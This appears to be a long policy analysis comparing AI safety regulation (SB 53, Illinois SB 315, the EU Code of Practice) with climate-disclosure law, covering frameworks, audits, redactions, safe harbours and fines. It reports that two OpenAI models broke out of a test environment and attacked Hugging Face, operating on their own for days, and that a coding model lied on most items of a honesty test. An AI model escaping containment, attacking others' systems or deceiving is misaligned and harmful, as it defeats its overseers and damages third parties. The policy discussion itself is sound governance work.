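OpenAI's handling of the uncertainty is harder to defend. It rated the model High for cybersecurity as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. But on autonomy, it treated the lack of evidence as a reason not to apply the safeguards, while admitting that it had no robust test for this ability and relied on substitutes. The card also included some evidence of the ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had seen the model keep making progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours, and OpenAI itself wrote that its simulated network attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".

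OpenAI had some protection in place, as it had been monitoring its internal use of such models for five months, but the monitoring checked activity after it happened. OpenAI concedes in the card that this would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal deployment.

OpenAI also published its interpretation only when it released the model. If the note in the system card had changed the framework, SB 53 would have required OpenAI to publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI presented the note as a clarification of what the text had always meant, and promised to make that meaning explicit in future versions. A developer that can relax its framework by reinterpreting it does not have to modify it or justify the change. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation.

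### What happened to the same commitments later in 2026

In July two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They reportedly operated on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the misalignment safeguards were now that long-range autonomy was no longer in doubt (Nolan, 2026).

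Critics also argued that the models had reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The definition of Critical is also loose. One test is whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems, and Johnston accepted that the flaws used against Hugging Face might not meet it. OpenAI specifies the safeguards that would end a halt, so it largely controls how long the halt lasts. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged preliminary evidence that another model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold.

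By then it was less clear that a breach of the Preparedness Framework would also breach SB 53. In February, OpenAI had disputed the Midas Project's reading of the framework but not its legal status. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with SB 53 and the Code. The Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. If the newer document is now OpenAI's framework under SB 53, the duty to comply may no longer cover promises that appear only in the older one.

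In September, the Midas Project also alleged that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control over a model, and had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This claim is much easier to check than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, because outsiders can look for a published document. In February, they were arguing about which column of a table contained a condition.

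### Anthropic's new scaling policy

Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place. It openly dropped that promise in version 3.0, released in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

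SB 53 probably did not require Anthropic to justify the change. Gallagher explains in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, that Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the act shortly before it took effect. Gallagher describes this framework as much thinner than the scaling policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. If it is Anthropic's legal framework, the 30-day rule applies to changes in it and not to changes in the scaling policy.

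SB 53 partly covers the scaling policy, because the act also forbids developers from making false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, wherever they make them. Anthropic could not legally have kept the pause promise on its website while secretly planning to ignore it. But it could withdraw the promise, since an honest withdrawal is not a false statement.

Anthropic gave reasons anyway. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company could not make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". That explanation would probably have satisfied the 30-day rule, had it applied. Anthropic would have had to publish the new policy and its justification, but nobody could have rejected the justification for being commercial or required the company to show that the new policy was as safe as the old one. BP would have faced that kind of scrutiny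 under Article 22.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason. He said that the old rules created great pressure to declare that Anthropic's models lacked dangerous abilities, because finding such abilities could force a commercially disastrous slowdown. He did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. Drafters still have to take this problem seriously, because a stricter promise gives a company a stronger reason to find no dangerous abilities when it runs the test that triggers its own pause.

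### Why promising less is safer

SB 53 punishes a company only for departing from its framework, so a specific promise is riskier than a vague one. Two other cases Gallagher recounts show that it is much easier to catch a company breaking a precise promise.

In August 2025 xAI, the developer of the Grok models, published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding, but anyone could see that the score exceeded the limit. Its later model Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%.

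Google's framework promised new evaluations if an update brought "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google released an updated mode of its Gemini 3 model that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google first said that its existing evaluations of the earlier model applied, and later that it had run additional ones. Most people would call the increase in score material, but a company can dispute whether an increase is "material" more easily than whether it exceeds a set figure such as 50%.

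A lawyer would advise a third company to write like Google. The lawyer would also suggest putting ambitious promises in a voluntary document and cautious ones in the legal document, which is how Gallagher interprets Anthropic's two frameworks.

One innocent explanation for having two documents is that a company whose own policy is laid out differently from the Code may find it easier to write a second one for regulators. The contents list of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* closely follows the Code's structure, with sections on risk identification, risk acceptance and risk tiers. The legal document can also cover more topics. OpenAI's has tiers for harmful manipulation, whereas the Preparedness Framework dropped persuasion from its categories in 2025. The prescribed list seems to have added a topic that the company had chosen to leave out.

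Fear of fines also can't explain all the vagueness. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, so a developer whose new model earned $10 million a week would lose far more by waiting three weeks for outside testers than by paying the fine. Gallagher sees this as a sign that the penalty is too low to stop developers from departing from their frameworks. It also means that breaking a precise promise would cost little in fines, so companies that avoid making one are probably more worried about investigations and bad publicity. Raising the penalty without setting minimum contents could therefore make matters worse, since companies could avoid the larger fines by making weak promises.

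A company can also write exceptions into its framework. The Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. To use the exception, OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. This is more respectable than a vague promise because readers know the conditions in advance. Anthropic had to rewrite its promise when it changed its policy for a similar reason.

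### Testing the remedies

Content minimums would address the incentive most directly, because a company cannot promise less than the minimum. The earlier suggestion was that companies should name the test and trigger for each capability threshold. A law that required the same for safeguards would have forced OpenAI to state in 2025 whether its misalignment safeguards depended on autonomy, and how it would measure autonomy. The same rule would have stopped Anthropic from publishing tiers without safeguards, if Gallagher's description is accurate. It would not have preserved the pause promise, which went well beyond anything a legislature is likely to require.

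Deciding who writes the minimums is difficult. The policy analyst Dean Ball considers it a strength that SB 53 isn't prescriptive, given how fast the technology changes. Gallagher accepts that legislators shouldn't write technical standards, but points to financial accounting, where an expert body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the rules under a regulator's supervision. No such body exists for AI. Until one does, a legislature could set minimums that require companies to be clear without choosing their safeguards for them, as in the rule about tests and triggers.

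Developers may not resist every minimum. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to amend SB 53 to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security. OpenAI made the request after its own models had behaved this way, so it may want to bind competitors to work that it now has to do anyway. That is a good reason for a legislature to accept the request.

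Keeping every version public takes little effort and would remove the need for groups like the Midas Project to track changes themselves. It would have made little difference in either February case, since anyone could already read the old and new texts. It would matter more for small edits that nobody notices, especially if developers had to mark the changes as the Code's changelog does.

Requiring companies to give reasons for each change is a weaker safeguard than it seems. Anthropic and BP both gave reasons when they retreated from earlier commitments. Having to explain a change exposes a company to criticism, which may discourage changes it could not defend in public. But any developer can justify a change at any time by saying, honestly, that its competitors are ahead.

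Two changes would strengthen the existing rule. California could require a developer to publish any change that loosens safeguards 30 days before it takes effect, while letting the developer tighten them at once. It could also treat any interpretation that removes a safeguard as a modification. Under both rules, OpenAI would have had to publish its reading of the cybersecurity table 30 days before relying on it, and critics could have challenged it before the release. Developers and regulators would disagree about how to classify changes that loosen one safeguard and tighten another. Counting any removal or reduction of a safeguard as a loosening would settle most of these cases, though it would delay some harmless edits.

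None of this helps if a developer expects that an ambitious promise will only get it into trouble. The "best efforts" wording of Article 22 is useful here. The developer whose rewritten safety promise required its misuse filter to block 95% of harmful requests by June might work hard and reach only 90%. If the law treats this as a breach, the next developer will promise 80%, or nothing. A best-efforts duty would excuse the miss if the developer had done the work and reported the shortfall.

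The same leniency would be a mistake for promises about the developer's own decisions. A developer fully controls whether it releases a model before the filter works or before outside testers have finished, so it can't try to keep such a promise and fail. SB 53 applies one strict duty to both kinds of promise. A better law would require best efforts on targets and full compliance on release conditions. A developer could then set an ambitious date for its filter without risking a violation, but could not release the model until it met the conditions.

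## Who reads the document, what may be left out, and who checks it

A strict promise about releasing models is of little use unless outsiders can see whether the company kept it. Each of these laws and standards therefore has an intended reader for the company's document, and the choice of reader largely determines what the company must reveal.

### Investors, the public and the regulator

IFRS S2 serves investors, lenders and other creditors, so it lets a company leave out information that is not material to them, even if it matters a great deal to others. The EU's standards, including ESRS E1, also cover a company's effects on people and the environment, an approach known as double materiality. Suppose a fertiliser maker sells in countries that do not tax nitrous oxide, a powerful greenhouse gas that escapes from fertilised fields. Under IFRS S2, it might conclude that these emissions do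 not threaten its profits and leave them out. Under the EU standards, it would have to report them if they significantly damaged the climate.

Requiring developers to disclose only what matters to investors would work badly for AI safety. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion plans a release that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $500 billion disaster. The expected loss to society is $500 million. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so their expected loss is at most $50 million. A report written for them could give the danger a tenth of the weight it deserves, and the gap would be wider for a larger disaster.

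SB 53 avoids this problem because it defines catastrophic risk by the harm to people and property, whoever suffers it. Developers publish their frameworks and also send confidential reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters. Under the Code, the main reader is the EU's AI Office.

### What outsiders learn about each model

Besides the framework, SB 53 requires a transparency report for every new frontier model and, according to the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, for every substantially modified version of an old one. Much of the report is ordinary product information, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the developer. Large developers also summarize their risk assessments and the other steps they took under their frameworks. They can put all of this in the system card they would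 normally publish with a new model.

The act doesn't say how detailed the summaries must be. It also leaves developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide that a modification is substantial enough to need a new report. Whether an update like Google's to Gemini 3 needs one therefore depends initially on Google's own criteria. Illinois's SB 315 will also require the summaries in a machine-readable format, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). That will make them easier to collect and compare, but they could still be vague.

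SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer deploys a model, and it defines deployment as making the model available to a third party. A developer that uses a powerful model only for its own work doesn't have to publish a report. This is a serious gap, since one of the two OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 was unreleased.

For such models, SB 53 relies on the internal-use summaries that large developers send to the Office of Emergency Services. A developer can replace the default three-month schedule with another "reasonable schedule" by telling the office in writing. Illinois has a similar rule, which Morrison Foerster reads as requiring the state agency to agree to the alternative schedule. Requiring agreement is an improvement, because a developer that could choose to report once a year could train a model, use it throughout the company and replace it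 before the state learned of it.

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required developers to publish their internal-use assessments. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the legislature replaced this requirement with confidential summaries to meet objections to the bill, and exempted the summaries from the state's public records law. The office must also limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The committee's analysis lists a duty for the office to review reports of critical safety incidents, but none to review the internal-use summaries. The office must report to the legislature every year from January 2027, but only on incidents, in anonymised and aggregated form. The office could therefore leave a summary describing an alarming risk unread, and nobody outside it would know.

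The Code (Samwald et al.) gives its regulator much more. The AI Office receives the unredacted framework and the full report on each model, with redactions to the report only where national security law requires them. The AI Office can accept the report up to 15 business days late if it considers that the provider is acting in good faith, but the provider must immediately send an interim report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. The provider must generally update the report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market.

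The public gets much less under the Code. A provider publishes a summary of its framework and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". It can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would make its safeguards less effective if published. It doesn't have to publish a summary for a model that is at least as safe as one that has already been through the Code's process. The Code doesn't specify who decides whether publication is necessary, so the provider will presumably decide first and the AI Office may disagree.

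This matters less for a signatory that California also covers, because it must publish a framework there anyway. A European developer with €300 million in revenue would be below California's threshold, and its customers might see a short summary or nothing.

Public readers are still needed when an expert also reads the document. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its framework over GPT-5.3-Codex only because OpenAI had published both the framework and the system card. Officials with the full documents might have found stronger evidence, but they might have been busy with another provider. A law can require a full version for the regulator and a redacted one for the public, and companies subject to both California's and the EU's rules already have to produce something close to this.

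### What a company may withhold

The International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) lets companies withhold commercially sensitive information about opportunities in narrow circumstances, but not information about risks. The exemption is in IFRS S1, the general standard that companies apply alongside IFRS S2. For example, a steelmaker negotiating for a site with a cheap supply of hydrogen could leave the site out of its report if the information was not already public, if publishing it could seriously reduce the benefit of the deal, and if more general wording would not solve the problem. The company would have to disclose that it had used the exemption and reconsider the omission at each reporting date. It could not use the exemption to hide the risk that its coal furnaces would have to close early.

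SB 53 allows redactions on broader grounds. A developer may redact information when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it in the published version, as far as the need for secrecy allows.

If a developer redacts the test score at which it would add safeguards against cyberattacks, and follows the act in doing so, readers can see that the framework contains a score and that the developer considers publishing it dangerous. They can't tell whether the developer is right or whether the score is embarrassingly high. The act sets a demanding test by allowing only "necessary" redactions, but nobody routinely applies it, because the developer doesn't have to send the state an unredacted copy. The duty to keep the full text for five years helps only if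 an investigator later asks for it.

AI laws can't copy the ISSB's rule directly, because publishing some information about AI risk could increase that risk. The details of a biological weapons test might help somebody build a weapon, whereas a steelmaker's emissions figures don't help anyone emit more. This reasoning supports the three security grounds for withholding information, but not the one for trade secrets. A better rule would let a developer cite trade secrets to withhold details of how it trains its models, but not its thresholds, test results or reasons for considering a safeguard adequate. It could still withhold those on security grounds.

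California could also copy the Code by requiring developers to send the state an unredacted framework. The state would need employees who could understand the frameworks, and it would have to store them securely because it would become another target for thieves. The Office of Emergency Services already has to protect the internal-use summaries, which may be just as sensitive.

### What a checker can find out

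An outside checker can ask whether a document covers the required topics, whether its statements are true, and whether the plan would work. The developer in the earlier example promised that its misuse filter would block 95% of harmful requests. Anyone with the framework and the law can check coverage in an afternoon. An auditor would need the outside security firm's test records to check whether the 95% figure is true.

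Even if the 95% figure is true, the plan might not work. Suppose an attacker can reword a blocked request and try again, and each attempt independently has a 5% chance of getting through. The chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is about 64%. The developer would have to limit repeated attempts or suspend suspicious accounts, and only someone who tested the whole system would discover this.

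The table shows what each set of rules pays for.

| Rules | Who checks | Required topics covered? | Statements true? | Would the plan work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFRS S2 | Nobody, unless national law requires it | No | No | No |
| UK listing rules, from 2027 | Anyone the company chooses to hire | Optional | Optional | No |
| EU sustainability reporting | An assurance provider, every year | Yes, to a limited level | Yes, to a limited level | No |
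| SB 53 | Nobody is required to | No | No | No |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Verifiers and auditors under state rules, if a developer hires one | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| SB 315, from 2028 | An independent auditor, every year | Yes | Yes, for material departures | No |
| The Code | Outside evaluators, and the AI Office | By the AI Office | By the AI Office, with evaluators' results as evidence | Partly, through tests of the model and its safeguards |

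### Assurance of climate reports

Assurance is an independent practitioner's opinion on information that a company has reported. The EU requires "limited" assurance for sustainability reports. The opinion covers whether the report follows the EU standards, including the process the company used to decide what was material, and the company's figures for activities that the EU classifies as green.

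For limited assurance, the practitioner does enough work to say that they have found nothing to suggest the report is materially wrong. Reasonable assurance, the stricter level normally used for financial accounts, requires an opinion that the report is right in all material respects. To check an airline's fuel figure, a practitioner giving limited assurance might interview the staff who compile it, compare it with last year's and ask about anything odd. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner would also test the airline's recording system and trace a sample of entries back to fuel invoices.

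Under the EU's 2022 reporting directive, the European Commission was to adopt standards for reasonable assurance by October 2028 if it found that moving to this level was feasible for auditors and companies. Omnibus I removed this step to stop the cost of assurance from rising.

The change matters more for emissions figures than for transition plans. More testing makes a figure for last year's emissions more reliable, but it can't do the same for a 2035 forecast. A practitioner can check that a company has approved the €200 million it says it will spend on new kilns, and ask whether its assumptions have any basis. Neither level of assurance would guarantee that the kilns will cut emissions as planned.

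The FCA's new rules for listed companies require less than the EU's do. A company must say whether it has obtained assurance of its sustainability reporting, but it doesn't have to obtain any. SB 53 similarly requires a large developer to state in its transparency report how far outside evaluators were involved, and the developer can comply by reporting that none were. Both rules depend on somebody reacting to what is disclosed. Investors can sell shares or vote against directors, but the people whom a dangerous model might harm often have no relationship with its developer.

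### The yearly audit in Illinois

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but California's legislature dropped the requirement in response to opposition. Illinois has now gone further than that version with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and an audit begin a year later. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after that has 90 days before its audit duty begins.

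WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reported that New York requires one audit, when a developer first qualifies. But Levi and colleagues and Morrison Foerster, who compare the three state laws in more detail, treat Illinois's as the only one that requires an audit.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to check the developer's compliance with Section 10. That section requires the developer to publish a framework and follow it, publish transparency reports, and send the state internal-use summaries, and it prohibits false statements about any of these. In the audit report, the auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls,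 including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority.

Levi and colleagues describe the audit as covering the act's obligations in general, but the duty to report safety incidents to the state is in Section 15, so an auditor might have no reason to look for an unreported incident unless the developer's framework promises to report incidents.

The auditor must have experience of working with experts in the safety of frontier models. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. The developer may require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises, and may restrict notes and copying. These limits are a sensible way to protect model secrets, but they will make the auditor's work hard to review later.

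Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. If those officials ask for the report, the developer can still give them a redacted version. A private auditor will therefore routinely see more than the state does. Section 10 sets no deadline for the auditor to finish.

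An audit like this would have helped in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, assuming the Preparedness Framework was the one that bound OpenAI. An auditor would have had to decide whether the framework required safeguards against misalignment and explain the decision in a signed report. OpenAI's internal records might have shown whether staff had always read the framework the way OpenAI said they did. But the report could have come many months after the release.

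Business groups doubted that auditors could do this work. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that Illinois would be requiring private actors to make "highly subjective determinations", according to WTOP News. The objection is fair when a framework promises to use outside experts "where appropriate", but the developer chose those words, and a specific promise would leave an auditor much less to interpret. Unfortunately, the audit gives developers another reason to be vague, because they must publish the report of their deviations from the framework.

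The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects more broadly that a proposed federal framework's third-party audits, among other requirements, rely on "methodologies and deliverables that do not yet exist". This is a strong objection to auditing whether a plan would work, because experts don't agree on how to measure the danger from a model, but a much weaker one to the Illinois audit, which mostly checks whether a company did what it said. An auditor doesn't need a settled science of AI risk to establish whether the company ran a test before release, or whether the published score matches the internal one.

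The small number of developers is likely to be a more lasting problem. Auditors of climate reports have hundreds or thousands of potential clients, but SB 315 covers only a handful of companies. Developers choose their auditors every year, and a specialist firm with five clients of similar size would lose a fifth of its income if one left. The ban on payment by results doesn't remove the resulting pressure to please clients. The state could reduce it by assigning auditors itself, or by requiring developers to keep the same auditor for several years and explain any early change.

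### California's optional verifiers

California has two AI auditing laws. SB 813 concerns independent verification organisations, which assess AI models. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to the trade publication CIO Dive.

Much of the detail of SB 813 is still to come. The act runs to fewer than 1,700 words in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*, a legal alert written before the signing, explains that the act leaves the rules for choosing and regulating the organisations to the state's Government Operations Agency.

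Those rules will have to define what verifiers check. CIO Dive describes the organisations as assessing whether AI models comply with state law. The legal alert and *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describe them as assessing the risks that models present. The two jobs need different skills. A lawyer or accountant could check whether a developer has published a justification for changing its framework, but judging whether a model could help somebody make a pathogen takes a biologist and people who know how to test models.

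The state should at least require each verifier to state in its report which of these it has done. Otherwise, a developer could advertise that an approved organisation had "verified" its model when the organisation had only compared the framework with SB 53's list of topics.

Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor, but both could be useful if a legislature later wanted to require audits, because it would not have to wait several years for the state to decide who was qualified. Illinois imposed its audit duty before building a system for deciding this, and relies on general requirements of competence and "generally accepted auditing standards". Auditors developed most such standards for financial accounts.

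### Checking whether the plan would work

Under the Code, outside evaluators test the model itself. For each systemic risk, a provider must have qualified independent evaluators run tests in addition to its own. They must get suitable access to the model, which can include a version with most of its safeguards removed, to see what it can do. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The evaluations must also test how well the safeguards work against deliberate attacks, so an evaluator could discover the problem with repeated attempts at the misuse filter.

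A provider can skip outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as one that has been through the process, or if the provider searched early and found no qualified evaluator. A public call that stays open for 20 business days can count as such a search. If it finds no one, the provider must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and explain the lack of an evaluator to the AI Office. A provider could abuse the search exception by setting conditions that no good evaluator would accept, so the AI Office should ask who applied and why they withdrew.

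The Code gives independent researchers unusually strong protection after a model's release. Unless the model qualifies as similarly safe, the provider must give an adequate number of them free access to it, including a version with the fewest safeguards. The provider must not retaliate against researchers who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. Outsiders may therefore learn more about a model from these researchers than from the provider's published summary.

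These evaluators don't audit the company. The provider assesses its own adherence to its framework, and the Code calls for outside assurance of its risk processes only "as appropriate". An auditor under SB 315 might report that a developer had run every promised test, even though a skilled attacker could get past its safeguards in a day. Evaluators under the Code might find those weaknesses but never learn that the provider had ignored its own rules on internal use. A developer subject to both Illinois and EU law will get both kinds of check, but neither law requires the auditor and evaluators to share their findings.

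The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that legislators were still revising in November, would have outside organisations judge directly whether a developer's plan works. According to *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, a federal under secretary would license independent verification organisations. Every "very large" frontier developer would have to hire one to continuously assess whether its framework, governance and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A federal law with strict enough audits could also simplify compliance in Illinois, where developers may rely on equivalent federal rules only if those rules require third-party audits. Morrison Foerster notes that similar provisions in California and New York have no such condition.

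If the licensing rules don't define "acceptable", private firms will set the limit on catastrophic risk that SB 53 doesn't, and developers will have a reason to hire the most lenient firm. Licensing can exclude incompetent firms but won't by itself stop competent ones from competing to be lenient. The under secretary could publish reference thresholds for all verifiers to apply, or occasionally have two of them assess the same model independently. If one firm regularly accepted risks that others rejected, the under secretary would have grounds to review its licence.

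## Penalties, lawsuits and protection for honest forecasts

When a company's conduct differs from its plan, the company may have lied, broken a promise, or made a sincere forecast that turned out wrong. The law has to treat these differently, because almost any plan will contain mistakes. Suppose a company publishes ten honest forecasts, each with an independent 80% chance of coming true. The chance that all ten come true is about 11%. If every miss could lead to a lawsuit, the company's lawyers would tell it to publish fewer forecasts, or ones too vague to be proved wrong.

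A safe harbour is a rule that shields a company from liability for certain statements, usually forecasts made in good faith. UK company law has a safe harbour that covers much climate reporting. California's SB 53 has a narrower one, which protects a developer from liability for statements about its safety framework, but not for failing to follow it.

### The UK safe harbour

Section 463 of the Companies Act 2006 covers the strategic report and the directors' report, which are parts of a company's annual report. If a statement in either report is untrue or misleading, a director must compensate the company for its loss only if the director knew this or was reckless, meaning they did not care whether the statement was true. A director is liable for an omission only if they knew it dishonestly concealed a material fact. Investors who relied on either report cannot sue the director for their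 own losses.

Suppose the pump manufacturer from the earlier example writes in its strategic report that it will halve its emissions by 2035 because its main supplier is switching to low-carbon steel. The supplier then goes bankrupt and the manufacturer misses the target. Its directors are not liable, even if a more careful board would have checked the supplier's finances. They could be liable if their engineers had told them beforehand that the target was impossible.

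Listed companies can also be liable to investors under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. There too, an investor has to show that a senior manager knew a published statement was untrue or misleading, or was reckless about whether it was. The rule used to be stricter for prospectuses, the documents companies publish when they sell shares to the public. Those responsible had to show that they reasonably believed what they wrote. Since January 2026, certain forecasts in a prospectus, including some about sustainability, have had protection closer to that for annual reports.

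Barristers at Erskine Chambers, a London set that specialises in company law, concluded in a legal opinion that people overstate directors' risk of liability over transition plans. The statutes support this conclusion, because a claimant would have to prove dishonesty or something close to it. A company suing its director would have to show that the statement itself caused it a loss, which is difficult when the complaint is that emissions fell too slowly.

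Financial-industry respondents to the UK government's consultation were still worried about liability. They have a point about documents outside the annual report, because section 463 applies only to named reports, and a separate plan on a company's website is not one of them. The Transition Plan Taskforce recommended a separate document, so a company that follows its advice may put its most detailed forecasts outside this safe harbour. Banks have the further problem that their plans depend on what thousands of borrowers do. A safe harbour also doesn't stop anyone from filing a weak claim, which a company must pay to defend.

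The government could deal with the first problem by extending section 463 to any transition plan that a company publishes under a legal duty. This modest change would leave the Financial Conduct Authority's powers alone, since section 463 protects directors from claims for compensation and not from regulatory penalties. The authority can fine a listed company that fails to take reasonable care over its announcements, and no statute caps the fine.

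Another model is US securities law, which since 1995 has protected a listed company's written forecast if the company labels it as a forecast and adds meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. The law also protects a forecast without warnings, unless the claimant proves that the speaker knew it was false. The rule on warnings rewards companies for disclosing their assumptions, as paragraph 14 of IFRS S2 requires for transition plans. But some courts have read that rule to protect even a forecast that the speaker knew was false, if the warnings were good enough. A legislature that copied it should expressly exclude dishonest forecasts.

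### A ruling on a net-zero claim

Safe harbours for company reports don't cover advertising. In 2022 three environmental groups, Friends of the Earth France, Greenpeace France and Notre Affaire à Tous, sued the oil company TotalEnergies under French consumer law. They objected to its claims that it aimed to be carbon neutral by 2050 and was a major player in the energy transition.

The Paris judicial court ruled in October 2025 that the claims were misleading. It ordered TotalEnergies to remove them and to pay each group €8,000, but dismissed the parts of the case about gas and biofuels. The court reasoned that consumers could believe that buying the company's products helped build a low-carbon economy, when TotalEnergies had not told them that it was still expanding oil and gas production. Scientific work in line with the Paris Agreement recommends against this expansion.

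In 2025, the court looked at what TotalEnergies was then doing but had left out of its advertising. It didn't need to decide whether the company would be carbon neutral in 2050, which nobody could know. A safe harbour for forecasts should likewise protect a company whose sincere forecast fails, but not one that publishes a forecast and hides present facts that contradict it.

### What SB 53 counts as a false statement

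SB 53 bans false statements about catastrophic risk by all frontier developers, including those below the revenue threshold, but its ban on false statements about compliance with a framework covers only large frontier developers. Neither ban applies to a statement that a developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances.

California's exception requires both conditions, so it protects less than the UK rule. Suppose a developer states in its transparency report that outside testers examined a model for three weeks, when they had only three days. If the author knew this, the statement is unlawful in California, and a director who did the same in a British strategic report would lose the protection of section 463. If the author relied on a signed record from the testing team that later proved wrong, the exception would probably apply. If the author honestly believed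 the figure but carelessly failed to check it, the exception probably would not apply, while section 463 would protect a director unless the carelessness amounted to recklessness.

California's test suits this kind of statement because a developer can find out how long its testers worked and can fairly be expected to check. Reasonableness is harder to judge when a developer predicts the abilities of a model it hasn't trained yet. The exception can still work there, because a court can ask what the developer knew at the time and whether it used a sensible method.

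The exception, however, covers only false statements, not the separate duty to comply with the framework. In the rewritten safety promise, the developer aimed to have its misuse filter block 85% of harmful requests by March 2027. If the developer sincerely expected to succeed but reached only 78%, the exception would protect it from a false-statement claim. But the Attorney General could still argue that the developer had failed to comply with its own framework, and good faith is no defence to that. The developer would be safer if it had published the target in a blog post, where only the false-statement rule applies.

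An AI law could fix this by treating a framework's forecasts, targets and statements about the present differently. A developer would be liable for a forecast, such as when a dangerous ability will arrive, only if it didn't believe the forecast or had no reasonable basis for it. Targets would come under the best-efforts duty proposed earlier. Statements about the present, such as "we monitor every test", would have to be true, with the existing exception for reasonable mistakes. A developer should also have to correct a forecast it no longer believes, because otherwise it could leave an old, reassuring forecast on its website indefinitely.

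### Who can sue under SB 53

Under SB 53, only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, so a customer, a rival company or a victim of a cyberattack cannot. The penalty depends on how severe the violation is and can reach $1 million per violation, according to the legal news site Regulatory Oversight (2025).

A large frontier developer can face a fine for failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report a critical safety incident, or failing to comply with its framework. The penalty provision covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the act without facing this fine, though it could face a claim under the state's general consumer law.

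The act doesn't say how to count violations. If a developer promises to test every model before release and skips the tests for one model that it offers through an app, a website and a business service, a court might find one violation or three. It might also count each day the model stayed available. The maximum total penalty could therefore be much higher than $1 million, but nobody will know until a court decides a case.

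The act protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report to the authorities, or to someone senior in the company, that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. It also protects them if they report violations of the act. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, whistleblowers can sue on their own behalf and recover their legal fees. Regulatory Oversight adds that relief is limited to injunctions and those fees.

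Suppose an engineer tells the Attorney General that her employer released a model without the promised tests, and the company fires her. Under SB 53, she can ask a court to order the company to stop retaliating, and the company may have to pay her legal fees. She can't recover lost salary under that law, although older Californian whistleblower law may help her. An engineer whose next job may be at one of the same few companies could reasonably decide to say nothing. Damages for lost pay would make the protection more credible at little cost to developers that don't retaliate.

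### What the fines amount to

New York's Attorney General enforces the state's RAISE Act, which allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature passed limits of $10 million and $30 million in 2025, but its agreement with Governor Hochul reduced them.

Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The table shows these limits for two developers, one at SB 53's revenue threshold and one with annual revenue of $40 billion.

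| Law | Maximum fine | At $500 million in revenue | At $40 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.2% of revenue | 0.0025% of revenue |
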